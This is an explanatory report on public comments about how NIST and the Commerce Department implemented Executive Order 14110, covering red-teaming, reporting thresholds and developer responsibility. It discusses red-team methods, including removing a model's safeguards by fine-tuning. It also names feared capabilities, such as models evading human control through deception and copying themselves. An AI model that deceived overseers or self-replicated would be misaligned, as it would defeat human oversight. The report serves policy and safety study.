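# Public comments on how NIST and the Commerce Department carried out Executive Order 14110 on AI

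## The executive order, the requests for comment and the basic terms

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence (AI), on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it can place duties on companies only through powers that Congress has granted. Biden assigned much of the work to the Department of Commerce, mostly to two of its agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary technical guidance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and surveys of defense-related industry. Between December 2023 and March 2025, the two agencies asked the public to comment on a list of questions, five draft documents (one of them twice) and two proposed rules. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, when the last comment period was still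 open and neither rule was final.

### What Biden asked of Commerce and NIST

The White House's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Most of it concerns departments other than Commerce. Sections 4.1, 4.2, 4.5 and 11 led to the rounds of public comment.

In section 4.1 of the order, Biden gave NIST 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely. One would be a generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published in 2023 for voluntary use. Another would extend NIST's guide to secure software development. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and write procedures for red-teaming, in which testers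 try to make a system fail or do damage. The red-teaming work included guidelines for managing the risks of what the order calls dual-use foundation models. NIST's US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), drafted these as NIST AI 800-1, the misuse guidelines.

In Section 4.2, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to. The Secretary was to do this under the Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep industry ready for national defense. Companies would have to describe their training activities and how they protected them, state who owned and held the finished model, and provide red-team results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster would have to report its location and total computing power.

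Section 4.2 required companies to report red-team results to the government, based on the guidance that NIST was to write under Section 4.1. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself. NIST's guidance was voluntary, but it could still have determined which tests a company had to report, so companies had reason to read the drafts closely.

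The rest of section 4.2 covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the renting of computing power, storage and networks from a cloud provider. Biden asked for a proposed rule requiring US providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. He also wanted foreign resellers of US cloud services to verify their customers' identities. BIS addressed both requests in the cloud rule of January 2024.

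Section 4.5 called for a report within 240 days on synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio and text that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. The report was to cover ways to trace where content came from, label and detect synthetic content, and stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Section 11(b) gave Commerce 270 days to write a plan for working with allies and standards bodies on international AI standards.

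### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

Most of the later arguments about scope go back to section 3(k) of the order. A model has to meet every part of the definition:

- **It is "trained on broad data".** A chess engine would fall outside, as would a program that learned only from X-rays.
- **It "generally uses self-supervision".** The model learns by predicting missing pieces of its data, without people labeling the examples. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions.
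- **It has "at least tens of billions of parameters".** Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The order gives no exact floor.
- **It is "applicable across a wide range of contexts".** This is the "foundation" part of the name: developers can build many products on one model.
- **It performs, "or could be easily modified" to perform, at a high level on dangerous tasks.** The tasks are those that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Potential is enough, and the order does not define "easily".

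The definition introduces three examples of such tasks with "such as", so the list is open-ended. The examples are substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws against a wide range of targets; and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. A model still meets the definition if its developer ships it with safeguards against the dangerous uses, such as training it to refuse.

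Applying the last part of this definition requires testing the model, and a company still planning a training run has no model to test. Biden therefore set temporary thresholds in section 4.2(b), to apply until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. Companies would have to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth of that. The biological threshold fits the definition poorly, because a model trained on little besides DNA has hardly been trained on "broad data".

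The test for computing clusters was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running at exactly that peak would reach the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical peak.

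### Weights, training compute, red-teaming and marginal risk

*Weights* are the numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that help determine a model's output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission, which is why the order requires companies to report how they protect them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, which can include removing the safeguards. In section 4.6, Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult separately on such models, through the assistant secretary for communications and information.

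*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A computing cluster's capacity is instead a rate, measured in operations per second. Training compute grows with the size of the model and the amount of training data. Developers can estimate it before training starts, which makes it convenient for regulators, but it is at best an indirect measure of what the model can do.

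The order defines *red-teaming* as structured testing for weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. For example, a biologist might spend days trying to get a model to explain how to culture a pathogen. The result depends on who is testing and how much access they have, and a test that finds nothing may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. When the comment rounds began, NIST (2023) was still asking in its request for information who should sit on a red team, whether small organizations could afford one, and whether to test the model, the system around it or a particular deployment.

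*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If a chatbot explains something dangerous that any university library also explains, its marginal risk on that point is small. The order does not define the term, but it partly implies the idea, since "lowering the barrier of entry" requires a comparison with some baseline. The order does not specify that baseline. A tester could compare a new model with a search engine or with the models already on the market, and the second comparison will usually make the new model look safer. NIST gave the concept a much larger role in its second draft of the misuse guidelines.

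### What an agency owes the people who comment

In a request for information (RFI), an agency asks questions before it has a draft and may use the answers as it sees fit. Draft voluntary guidance will not be binding even in its final form, and an agency that invites comments on it usually does so by choice. A proposed rule is the published draft of a binding regulation. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules, generally requires an agency to publish such a draft and take comments. If the agency then issues a final rule, it must give a reasoned response to the significant comments.

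An agency has to answer comments only when it issues a final rule. Neither of the two BIS proposals had become final when Trump revoked the order, so BIS had not yet had to explain which objections it accepted. NIST was never required to explain its decisions, but it volunteered a short explanation for the misuse guidelines. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits feedback from more than 70 experts and lists five main changes, without identifying who had asked for each one.

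### The comment rounds

NIST opened the first round with a request for information (RFI) on December 21, 2023. It accepted up to 25 pages per submission and said it preferred specific, actionable information to general statements. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Multi Trade NIST Extension Request*, twelve business groups, including the Business Roundtable, TechNet and BSA, asked for at least 60 more days. NIST refused. The Chamber complained in *U.S. Chamber Comments on NIST's Assignments* that businesses could therefore give only limited feedback, and warned of "potentially inferior rules". NIST probably refused because of the order's deadlines. Most of its texts were due 175 days after the RFI closed, and a 60-day extension would have used up about a third of that time.

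NIST's list of comments received has 242 entries. Thirteen are anonymous, and a few commenters filed more than once. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI all filed, as did National Nurses United, Greenpeace USA and the Cleveland Clinic. Three music industry bodies filed a joint comment, and twenty states filed another. Many entries list only a private individual's name.

The comments on the RFI are filed on the government's comment website under docket number NIST-2023-0009. A docket is the public file in which an agency collects the comments on one document. NIST's email bulletin, *Reminder to Submit Comments by 2/2/2024*, gives this number, and NIST's next notice, published in May (NIST 2024), points readers to the RFI comments under it. The Federal Register notice of the RFI gave commenters the wrong number, NIST-2023-0309, which looks like a mix-up with the notice's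 internal reference, 231218-0309.

The May notice covered four drafts that NIST prepared in April: the generative AI profile of the AI RMF (NIST AI 600-1), the secure development practices (SP 800-218A), the plan for global engagement on standards (AI 100-5) and the report on synthetic content (AI 100-4). NIST drew on the RFI answers for three of them and relied on a January 2024 workshop for the secure development practices. The public had 26 days to comment on all four.

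The first draft of the misuse guidelines followed in July. NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) asked, among other things, what would make the draft's objectives hard to meet in practice and how misuse risk varies with the way a developer releases a model. The second draft came out on January 15, 2025, and NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) gave the public two months to respond.

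BIS ran its two comment rounds alongside these. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) announced the cloud rule, and the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) gives its docket number. Part of that rule predates the AI order, since Commerce had taken comments in 2021 on how cloud providers should identify their customers. The proposal for regular reports from AI developers and cluster owners appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. By then BIS had collected some of the same information through a mandatory survey that it sent to companies on January 26, two days before the order's 90-day deadline.

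The opening dates below are those of the Federal Register notices.

| Document | Docket number | Opened | Closed | Comments, where known | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST request for information | NIST-2023-0009 | December 21, 2023 | February 2, 2024 | 242 entries on NIST's list | NIST used the answers in three of the four April 2024 drafts |
| BIS cloud rule | 240119-0020 | January 29, 2024 | April 29, 2024 | | Still a proposal when Trump revoked the order |
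| Four NIST drafts of April 2024 | NIST-2024-0001 | May 7, 2024 | June 2, 2024 | | Final versions in 2024 |
| Misuse guidelines, first draft | 240802-0209 | August 8, 2024 | September 9, 2024 | Feedback from more than 70 experts | Second draft in January 2025 |
| BIS reporting rule | BIS-2024-0047 | September 11, 2024 | October 11, 2024 | | Still a proposal when Trump revoked the order |
| Misuse guidelines, second draft | NIST-2025-0001 | January 15, 2025 | March 15, 2025 | | Trump revoked the order five days into the round |

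NIST refused any comment that came with a request for confidentiality, but BIS let companies file a confidential version alongside a public one for its reporting rule. A company that wanted to support its argument to NIST with internal test results had to make them public, so the NIST dockets are a better guide to what companies were willing to say in public than to everything they knew.

### The revocation

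Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, as one of 78 items listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This ended the president's instruction to the agencies but did not by itself withdraw what they had published. Trump also told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the listed orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

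Three days later Trump gave more specific instructions on AI in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told his science adviser, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser to immediately review all actions taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify any that conflicted with or obstructed a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as the law allowed. Where that would take time, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime. Trump did not name any NIST document or either of the BIS proposals, so what happened to each depended on the review.

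Part of the legal basis for the cloud rule also remained. The rule's customer identification part comes from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021, and which is not on the revocation list. The White House confirmed in a March 17, 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which Biden had invoked for the AI part, was still in effect.

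The last comment round continued after the executive order behind it was revoked. On February 4, 2025, NIST updated its web page for the second draft of its misuse guidance and left the invitation to comment in place. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) is dated March 14, almost eight weeks after the revocation.

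## Industry's case for voluntary guidance divided by role

NIST grouped the questions in its request for information under three headings: safety and security, synthetic content, and global technical standards. The safety and security section, the longest, covered the generative AI companion to the AI RMF, methods for evaluating what AI systems can do, and red-teaming. For the companion, NIST asked how to divide the work of managing risk among developers (who build a model), deployers (who use it in a product or service), and end users. It also asked what each tool or practice would cost and how easily companies could adopt it.

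Technology companies and their trade associations broadly agreed that NIST's guidance should be voluntary, flexible and divided by role. They reasoned that an AI system's risk depends on what people use it for, and that developers, deployers and users control different things. They also said that methods for measuring risk were immature, and that companies working in many countries needed international standards to avoid conflicting national ones.

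On January 9, 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and eleven other associations jointly asked for more time, saying that the questions were complex and that NIST had published them during the holidays. After NIST refused, eight of the twelve filed their own comments by the deadline, according to NIST's list. One of these comments was SIIA (2024), from the Software & Information Industry Association, which has nearly 400 member companies. Business Roundtable (2024), from an association of chief executives, acknowledged the order's deadlines but urged NIST to take as long as the work deserved.

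The short deadline probably made some comments to NIST less detailed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote one paragraph on red-teaming, mostly asking for industry-specific guidance. But Microsoft (2024) wrote more than two dozen numbered recommendations in the same six weeks, so a company with its own specialists could still answer in depth.

### Risk and use

BSA (2024), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, wanted companies to do impact assessments only for high-risk systems. In an impact assessment, a company works out what harm a system could do and how to reduce it. BSA mainly describes high-risk systems as those that decide whether someone gets a job, a loan, housing, health care or something similarly important. A program that guesses which fonts a document uses would not need an assessment.

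Microsoft pointed out that the same behavior can be a fault in one product and useful in another. A system that answers questions about a document should stick to what the document says, while one that helps a novelist can make things up. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2024) wanted NIST to write guidance for particular applications rather than for models in general.

BSA's description works well for hiring and lending, but badly for the dangers in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. It covers a program that screens job applicants, but not a chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen, because the chatbot decides nothing about anyone's job or loan. A shop that uses the same model to answer customers' questions has a low-risk use, but the model still has the same capabilities. In its *Response to Request for Information* (2024), the Future of Life Institute,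 an advocacy group, asked NIST to consider minimum criteria for unacceptable risks.

The companies that build or sell the largest models also considered a model's capabilities, not just its use, when assessing risk. According to OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), the company tracks four areas of risk in its models: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. It tries to learn what a model can do before adding safeguards. Microsoft prioritizes red-teaming for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and for high-risk systems.

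### Developers, deployers and users

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2024) divided responsibility according to what each company controls. A developer chooses the training data and the tests, so it is best placed to manage risks in the model itself. A deployer decides what the model is for and often deals directly with the people who use it, so it is better placed to judge the risks of that use. For example, a hospital that buys a model to summarize patients' notes cannot inspect the training data, but it knows what could happen if a summary leaves out an allergy.

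A deployer such as a hospital can only do its part if the developer tells it enough about the model. ITI said a deployer might need to know about the training data, the system's limits and intended uses, and how the developer tested it and dealt with bias. BSA also wanted developers to pass on whatever a deployer reasonably needs for an impact assessment. But ITI acknowledged that companies had no consistent way of providing this information. It also warned that disclosure could help attackers or reveal private data and business secrets. A deployer might therefore be responsible for risks it lacks the information to judge.

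The Chamber asked NIST how far deployers could rely on red-teaming by their vendors. OpenAI thought they should not rely on it entirely. It publishes its main findings but wants developers who build on its models to run further tests for their own products. None of these commenters settled who should be responsible for a danger that both sets of tests miss.

BSA argued that deployers should do the monitoring because developers cannot see how customers use a system. That is true of software that customers run on their own machines, but much less true when they reach a model through the developer's servers. Microsoft said that it monitors AI systems for malicious activity and misuse, and it described itself as a developer, deployer and user of AI. Because one company can have several roles, guidance divided by role would have to assign responsibilities by activity.

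The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked NIST to write guidance for deployers and users as well as developers, and to consider whether cloud providers needed their own. Companies kept asking for guidance divided by role after the RFI closed. In *IBM to NIST*, Livesay (2024) reports that IBM wanted clearer roles in the draft secure development practices.

### Immature measurement

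Microsoft made the most detailed case that AI testing was not ready for firm standards. It said researchers had no widely recognized way to prove that a test measures what it is supposed to. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, can mislead if the questions have leaked into a model's training data, because the model may be repeating answers it was trained on.

Microsoft also explained why one set of tests cannot simply serve every product. It compared a system that summarizes sales tables with one that summarizes emails. Someone could hide malicious content in the input to either, but no single test input would work for both. A tester who uses questions written for one system on the other will get mostly error messages. Microsoft wanted NIST to define what makes a test valid and reliable, and then keep a catalog of tests that meet those criteria.

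OpenAI described a study of whether GPT-4, then its leading model, helped people find information about creating biological threats. It recruited biology experts and students and randomly assigned half to use the internet and other non-AI sources, and half to use the same sources plus GPT-4. OpenAI found at most a mild improvement from GPT-4, too small to be conclusive. It also said nobody yet knew how much extra information would mean significantly more risk. A larger study might have measured the improvement more precisely, but NIST still would not have known from it where to set a limit. OpenAI also warned that such studies are expensive because they need many participants, a lot of each participant's time and strict security.

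CCIA said that good benchmarks for generative AI did not yet exist. It admitted that its members lacked the knowledge to test whether a model would help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. ITI listed ten kinds of existing techniques and metrics, but several, such as counting true and false positives, are hard to apply to a chatbot's free-form answers because they suit programs that sort things into categories. CCIA, ITI and OpenAI all had doubts about relying on any single technique for synthetic content.

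Weak tests also make it hard to show that a model is safe, which complicates industry's case. They are a good reason to leave numerical limits out of guidance, but a poor reason to skip testing or keep the results private. In its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), the research institute Data & Society also said that AI safety methods lacked scientific validity, and it wanted NIST to build agreement on methods that were empirically sound and protected people's rights. Under Microsoft's catalog, guidance would also become firmer as tests improved, so Microsoft treated the immaturity of testing as partly a problem for NIST to work on.

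### Who should red-team, and when

The companies and associations disagreed more sharply about red-teaming.

| Commenter | When to red-team | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Every system, before and after release | The builder or an outside security consultant |
| Microsoft | Mainly high-risk systems and frontier models | For high-risk systems, a team independent of the product's developers |
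| BSA | Systems that pose significant risks | The company's own staff may do it |
| ITI | As far as the system's risk justifies | Possibly employees from outside the development team |
| OpenAI | Mostly before major releases | Outside experts working with OpenAI, as well as internal teams |

CCIA had the strictest position on when to test. It said that an organization "should never build an AI system it is incapable of red-teaming", that both small and large organizations could afford to do it, and that testing should continue after release. Microsoft rejected red-teaming as a "universal requirement", partly because a typical exercise led by outside experts cost $25,000 to $75,000 in early 2024, by its estimate. At that price, a company with ten AI products would pay $250,000 to $750,000 to test each one once.

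Part of this disagreement may be about what "red-teaming" means. CCIA said that people use the term for attempts to exploit security flaws, for hostile prompts meant to produce bad outputs, and for exploring the limits of what a system can do. A small company could afford an afternoon of hostile prompts more easily than the exercise Microsoft put a price on. CCIA also preferred general principles to checklists, because attackers do not follow checklists. Under its rule, companies would therefore have had to test, but many kinds of exercise could have counted as a test.

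BSA wanted policies to accept internal red-teaming because outside testers might see confidential information. ITI said there was not yet a mature pool of AI red-teamers for companies to hire. Microsoft tries to make its internal team independent by having it report, in most cases, to an executive other than the one in charge of the product. OpenAI recruits outside specialists and screens them for conflicts of interest.

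An internal team still works for the company that wants to release the product, whichever executive it reports to. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that outside testers have enough access, independence, expertise and resources to examine models properly. OpenAI's arrangement met this only in part, since OpenAI chose the testers. The shortage of outside testers that ITI described was a practical obstacle in early 2024, but the pool is unlikely to grow if companies do all their testing in-house. OpenAI itself wanted a larger and more varied group of outside experts to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

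CCIA and Microsoft agreed that testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material poses a legal problem, because the tester may have to make it produce some, which can be a crime. CCIA asked for guidance on how to test legally. Microsoft wanted policymakers to explore a safe harbor, which would legally protect companies that do this testing under agreed conditions. NIST cannot grant this protection through voluntary guidance.

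### International standards

Nearly all of ITI's members operate globally, and ITI worried about the cost of following different rules in each country. Governments already used different terms for the most powerful models. The order refers to "dual-use foundation models", the EU's AI Act to "general purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the G7 to "advanced AI systems". ITI noted that these definitions differ slightly, so a company might have to check the same model against each one. BSA warned that standards written for a single country could hinder a common approach.

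Microsoft, BSA, ITI and CCIA pointed NIST to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI, published in December 2023. Microsoft liked that outside assessors could check a company against it. ITI wanted NIST to contribute its work to the international standards bodies so that experts would not have to keep writing documents that match NIST's terms to international ones, as they had for the AI RMF.

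A common standard could save companies much duplicated work, but ISO/IEC 42001 covers management, so an assessor can confirm that a company has a process for handling risks without finding out whether a particular model helps people make weapons. ITI acknowledged that there were no agreed global standards for each part of the AI RMF, and it called for more work on testing and risk thresholds. In early 2024, many of the hardest questions facing NIST had no international answers that it could adopt.

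NIST asked how to include a wider range of people in writing standards. ITI replied that technical experts from industry and government should lead, and suggested faster visas for foreign experts who attend meetings in the United States. Faster visas might bring in more countries, but they would do little for patients, workers or others who are affected by AI and have no employer to pay for the trip.

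### From flexible to voluntary

The industry argument is stronger for flexible guidance than for voluntary guidance, because a law can also vary duties by risk and role. BSA observed that privacy and security laws around the world already do this, and wrote of "role-based obligations" for AI without insisting that they be voluntary. The Center for American Progress (2024), a liberal think tank, also distinguished developers from deployers, but wanted NIST to define requirements for each.

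To justify voluntary guidance, and not just flexible guidance, industry also had to show that companies would manage the risks without being forced to. ITI and CCIA said that their members were already using the AI RMF, and Microsoft described its internal reviews at length. These comments are some evidence that large companies found voluntary guidance useful, but they come from the companies and their own associations and are little guide to developers that did not comment. The Chamber argued for flexibility on the more practical ground that businesses differ greatly in size and resources, and one detailed framework might require specialists that many of them do not have.

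Commenters also worried about how other parts of government would use NIST's guidance. ITI warned that the reporting duty in section 4.2 of the order would make red-teaming "de facto mandatory" for developers of dual-use foundation models. It therefore wanted guidance that companies could adapt as testing methods changed. CTA was concerned that agencies regulating particular industries might apply one general NIST guideline in different ways. A company selling the same AI system to banks and hospitals would then have to satisfy both a bank regulator and a health regulator.

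## The case for testing and reporting by developers of the most capable models

Some researchers and nonprofit groups wanted developers to test the most capable models before release, let outsiders check them, and share information with the government, which is roughly what ITI warned against. They worried most about severe harm from these models, such as a pandemic or a large cyberattack. They thought that a model could gain a dangerous ability before anyone expected it, that its developer would be best placed to notice, and that commercial pressure could discourage the developer from acting or telling anyone.

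Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) made one of the fullest versions of this case in *Response to the RFI related to NIST’s assignments under the Executive Order*. All three worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in Oxford, but gave their own views, not the centre's. They agreed with industry that the burden should depend on a model's impact, and suggested estimating impact roughly from training compute and the number of people a model affects.

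### Unexpected abilities

Developers train a general model to predict its data, but they do not choose each ability it gains. Schuett and colleagues warned that some dangerous abilities could be unexpected and hard to detect. Gruetzemacher (2024) described an approach to testing, known as "evals", that is used to look for such risks.

Two models together may also do what neither can do alone. In *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) pointed out that chatbots could already help people use biological design tools. These are specialized models for predicting or designing proteins, viruses and other biological material. A developer that tested only its chatbot could miss what the two can do together.

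In *FLI Response to NIST* (2024), the Future of Life Institute asked for a wider definition of a dual-use foundation model, partly because general models can have hidden abilities. It proposed changing one "and" in the order's definition to "or", so that a model could qualify by being either dangerous or both large and general. The definition would then cover a small, specialized model that could design pathogens, but also every large general model, even one that seemed harmless.

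In early 2024 there was little evidence that chatbots had made biological attacks easier. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, acknowledged that current models did not seem to raise the risk significantly, citing studies by OpenAI and the research organization RAND. They also noted that an ability may seem to appear suddenly only because of how people measure it. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, it completes the task about 11 percent of the time. If it succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, that rises to about 60 percent. The model may have improved gradually, but a tester who records only complete successes will see a jump.

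Esvelt and colleagues wanted finer scores that would show the gradual improvement. One is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the probability a model gives an answer and the truth (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4, its score improves from 0.64 to 0.36, even if it picks a wrong answer both times. Testers could then notice an ability developing, but only if they started measuring early. The jump may still matter in practice, since someone making a weapon needs every step to work.

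### What developers can see

The Future of Life Institute argued that developers should carry most of the responsibility because they know the most about a model's training, behavior, safeguards and weak points, and often keep this information private. There are also far fewer developers of advanced models than deployers, which makes developers easier to oversee. Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke (2024) of the University of California, Berkeley, added in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)* that rules for particular uses can overlook problems that arise early in development.

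But a developer may not recognize a danger. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) noted that the knowledge needed to judge nuclear risks may be classified or concentrated in the federal government. It also warned that some weaknesses arise only when a company builds a model into a larger system and gives it privileges, such as access to sensitive data. A developer would not find these weaknesses by testing the model in isolation.

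These are good reasons to involve other people, but before release only the developer can give them access to the model. IAPS suggested that developers work with government agencies or pay more to attract the right specialists. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to keep monitoring models after release for misuse and unexpected abilities.

### Commercial pressure

The Future of Life Institute said that a company can follow the AI RMF without reducing a serious risk, as long as it documents the risk and decides that the risk is acceptable to the company. The institute wanted companies to set limits in advance so that they could not move them when profits were at stake. Pannu and colleagues observed that most leading AI groups had not publicly explained how they tested for biosecurity risks.

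But companies had disclosed some information voluntarily. OpenAI had published its study of biological threats, and both it and Anthropic had published policies linking test results to safeguards. Secrecy can also be responsible. Pannu and colleagues cited advice from members of a federal biosecurity board to share the basic result of dangerous virus research without the methods.

Schuett and colleagues called the two companies' policies an important but insufficient step, and wanted every developer of a dual-use foundation model to publish such a policy. IAPS noted that the policies were hard to compare because they used different methods and definitions. These commenters' reasons for expecting competition to discourage disclosure were stronger than their evidence that it had. Such evidence would be hard for outsiders to find, because it would consist of results that companies never published.

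### Testing a model with and without its safeguards

Esvelt and colleagues proposed that testers examine each new model twice before release, first with its safeguards in place and then after fine-tuning (further training) to remove them.

The testers would range from non-experts to specialists. The range matters because a non-expert may not know what to ask, or notice when the model is wrong. Esvelt and colleagues cited a RAND exercise as an example, though it did not include the two-version comparison they proposed. As IAPS describes it, RAND formed 14 teams of three researchers and had each team plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Some teams could use one of two chatbots as well as the internet, and others had only the internet. Eight specialists in security and biology then judged the plans.

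Testers could also give the model multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions that another model grades, and practical tasks such as reconstructing a virus's genome. Some of this work would need a secure setting or a harmless substitute for the real experiment. For the second version, testers would need permission to fine-tune the model, or the developer would have to fine-tune it for them.

The results would then affect how the developer could release the model:

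| With safeguards | Without safeguards | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Below the danger threshold | Below the danger threshold | No restriction because of this test |
| Below the danger threshold | Above the danger threshold | No open release of the weights |
| Above the danger threshold | Above the danger threshold | No public release until the developer fixes the problem |

Esvelt and colleagues suggested the response in the middle row. A developer could still offer that model through its own servers, where it controls the safeguards. The top row follows from the same reasoning. The bottom row comes from Pannu and colleagues. They opposed the public release of any system that would provide new information for creating pandemic pathogens until its developer had changed it or added safeguards that fine-tuning could not remove.

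Pannu and colleagues thought people should sometimes have access to a model with a dangerous ability. Vaccine developers, for example, might need a powerful design tool whose health benefits exceed its risks. Esvelt and colleagues suggested that agencies could host some models themselves and check who was using them.

The procedure needs a threshold, but Esvelt and colleagues did not propose a number. As with any red-teaming, the result also depends on how hard the testers try. Small exercises can miss real differences between conditions. RAND's had 14 teams across three conditions, an average of fewer than five per condition, so it could have missed anything but a large difference.

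Data & Society's doubts about AI safety methods also apply here, and Schuett and colleagues conceded that the link between test results and real harm was still unclear. They wanted developers to improve the tests while using them, and to share the results unless doing so would be harmful. This approach is reasonable if a bad result leads to more caution, but riskier if companies treat a good result as proof of safety.

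### Rules, estimates and priorities

Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to combine rules like the one above with estimates of risk. Nuclear plant operators, for example, follow detailed regulations and also keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below 1 in 100,000 per year. An AI developer might commit not to release a model that raised the chance of a biological attack on US soil by more than 0.1 percent.

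That example shows that a numerical limit would need a precise definition. It does not specify whether the limit is absolute or relative, or what period it covers. If the chance of an attack were 1 percent, an increase of 0.1 percentage points would bring it to 1.1 percent, but a relative increase of 0.1 percent would bring it only to 1.001 percent. The first limit therefore allows an increase a hundred times as large. NIST returned to risk limits in its misuse guidelines.

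These commenters also disagreed about which dangers should come first. Pannu and colleagues wanted NIST to spend its limited time on pandemics before threats such as anthrax, which does not spread efficiently between people. The Future of Life Institute wanted limits that would halt a project or force changes to it, and it wanted them to cover fraud, misinformation and child sexual abuse material as well as catastrophic harm. It also asked NIST to write standards for military AI, which the order mostly exempted.

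### Outside testers

CSET described three ways to organize red-teaming: employees run the whole exercise, employees design it and outside experts carry it out, or an independent organization does everything. CSET wanted all three used for the most capable models.

The Future of Life Institute preferred government testers. Where that was not feasible, it wanted NIST to set criteria for the expertise and independence of private testers. It also wanted testers to get the exact model that the developer planned to release, details of its safeguards, and the results of internal tests. IAPS wanted outside testers to have enough authority over the methods and scope of their tests, because a developer that controls these can steer testers away from a problem.

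Giving outside testers more access also increases the risk of a leak. The Future of Life Institute suggested that outsiders work on the developer's premises under nondisclosure agreements. IAPS preferred special research interfaces that would let testers fine-tune a model, for example, without exposing its weights. CSET said developers should also secure the records of red-teaming, since these contain the prompts and the model's responses. An attacker could reuse the prompts from a successful test.

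IAPS wanted developers to give testers time, funding and computing power, but acknowledged that this could undermine the testers' independence. It suggested public funding or public computing power as a remedy. It also wanted NIST to ask evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and is not on NIST's list of commenters, what resources they needed.

Figures from IAPS show how much exercises called "red-teaming" can differ. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI hired 50 experts for 10 to 40 hours each at about $100 an hour, or $50,000 to $200,000 in total fees. At a 2023 hacking conference, about 2,200 people had 50 minutes each to attack several companies' models. That is up to about 1,800 hours of testing, within OpenAI's range of 500 to 2,000, but 50 minutes is too short to plan a complicated attack. Apollo Research, which tests models, asked NIST to standardize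 what counts as an evaluation, a red-teaming exercise or a benchmark.

### Incidents and leaks

Testing before release will miss some problems, so several commenters also proposed ways to deal with incidents. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to report safety incidents to the authorities, including, where appropriate, dangerous abilities they discovered and attempts to get around safeguards.

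CSET thought the United States would need several kinds of incident reporting, because each has drawbacks. Mandatory reporting is more consistent but creates paperwork and adapts slowly. Voluntary reporting is more flexible, but companies may leave out what they don't want to disclose. Members of the public can start reporting quickly and may notice new kinds of harm, but their reports vary most in quality. CSET wanted mandatory reporting for serious or novel incidents, with the number of people exposed counting toward seriousness. Otherwise, a long-running fault that did a little harm to millions of people might never qualify.

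IAPS asked developers to prepare response plans for dangerous abilities, share them with relevant agencies, and be ready to withdraw a model entirely. Schuett and colleagues noted that customers running critical infrastructure might need a fallback if a developer paused its model.

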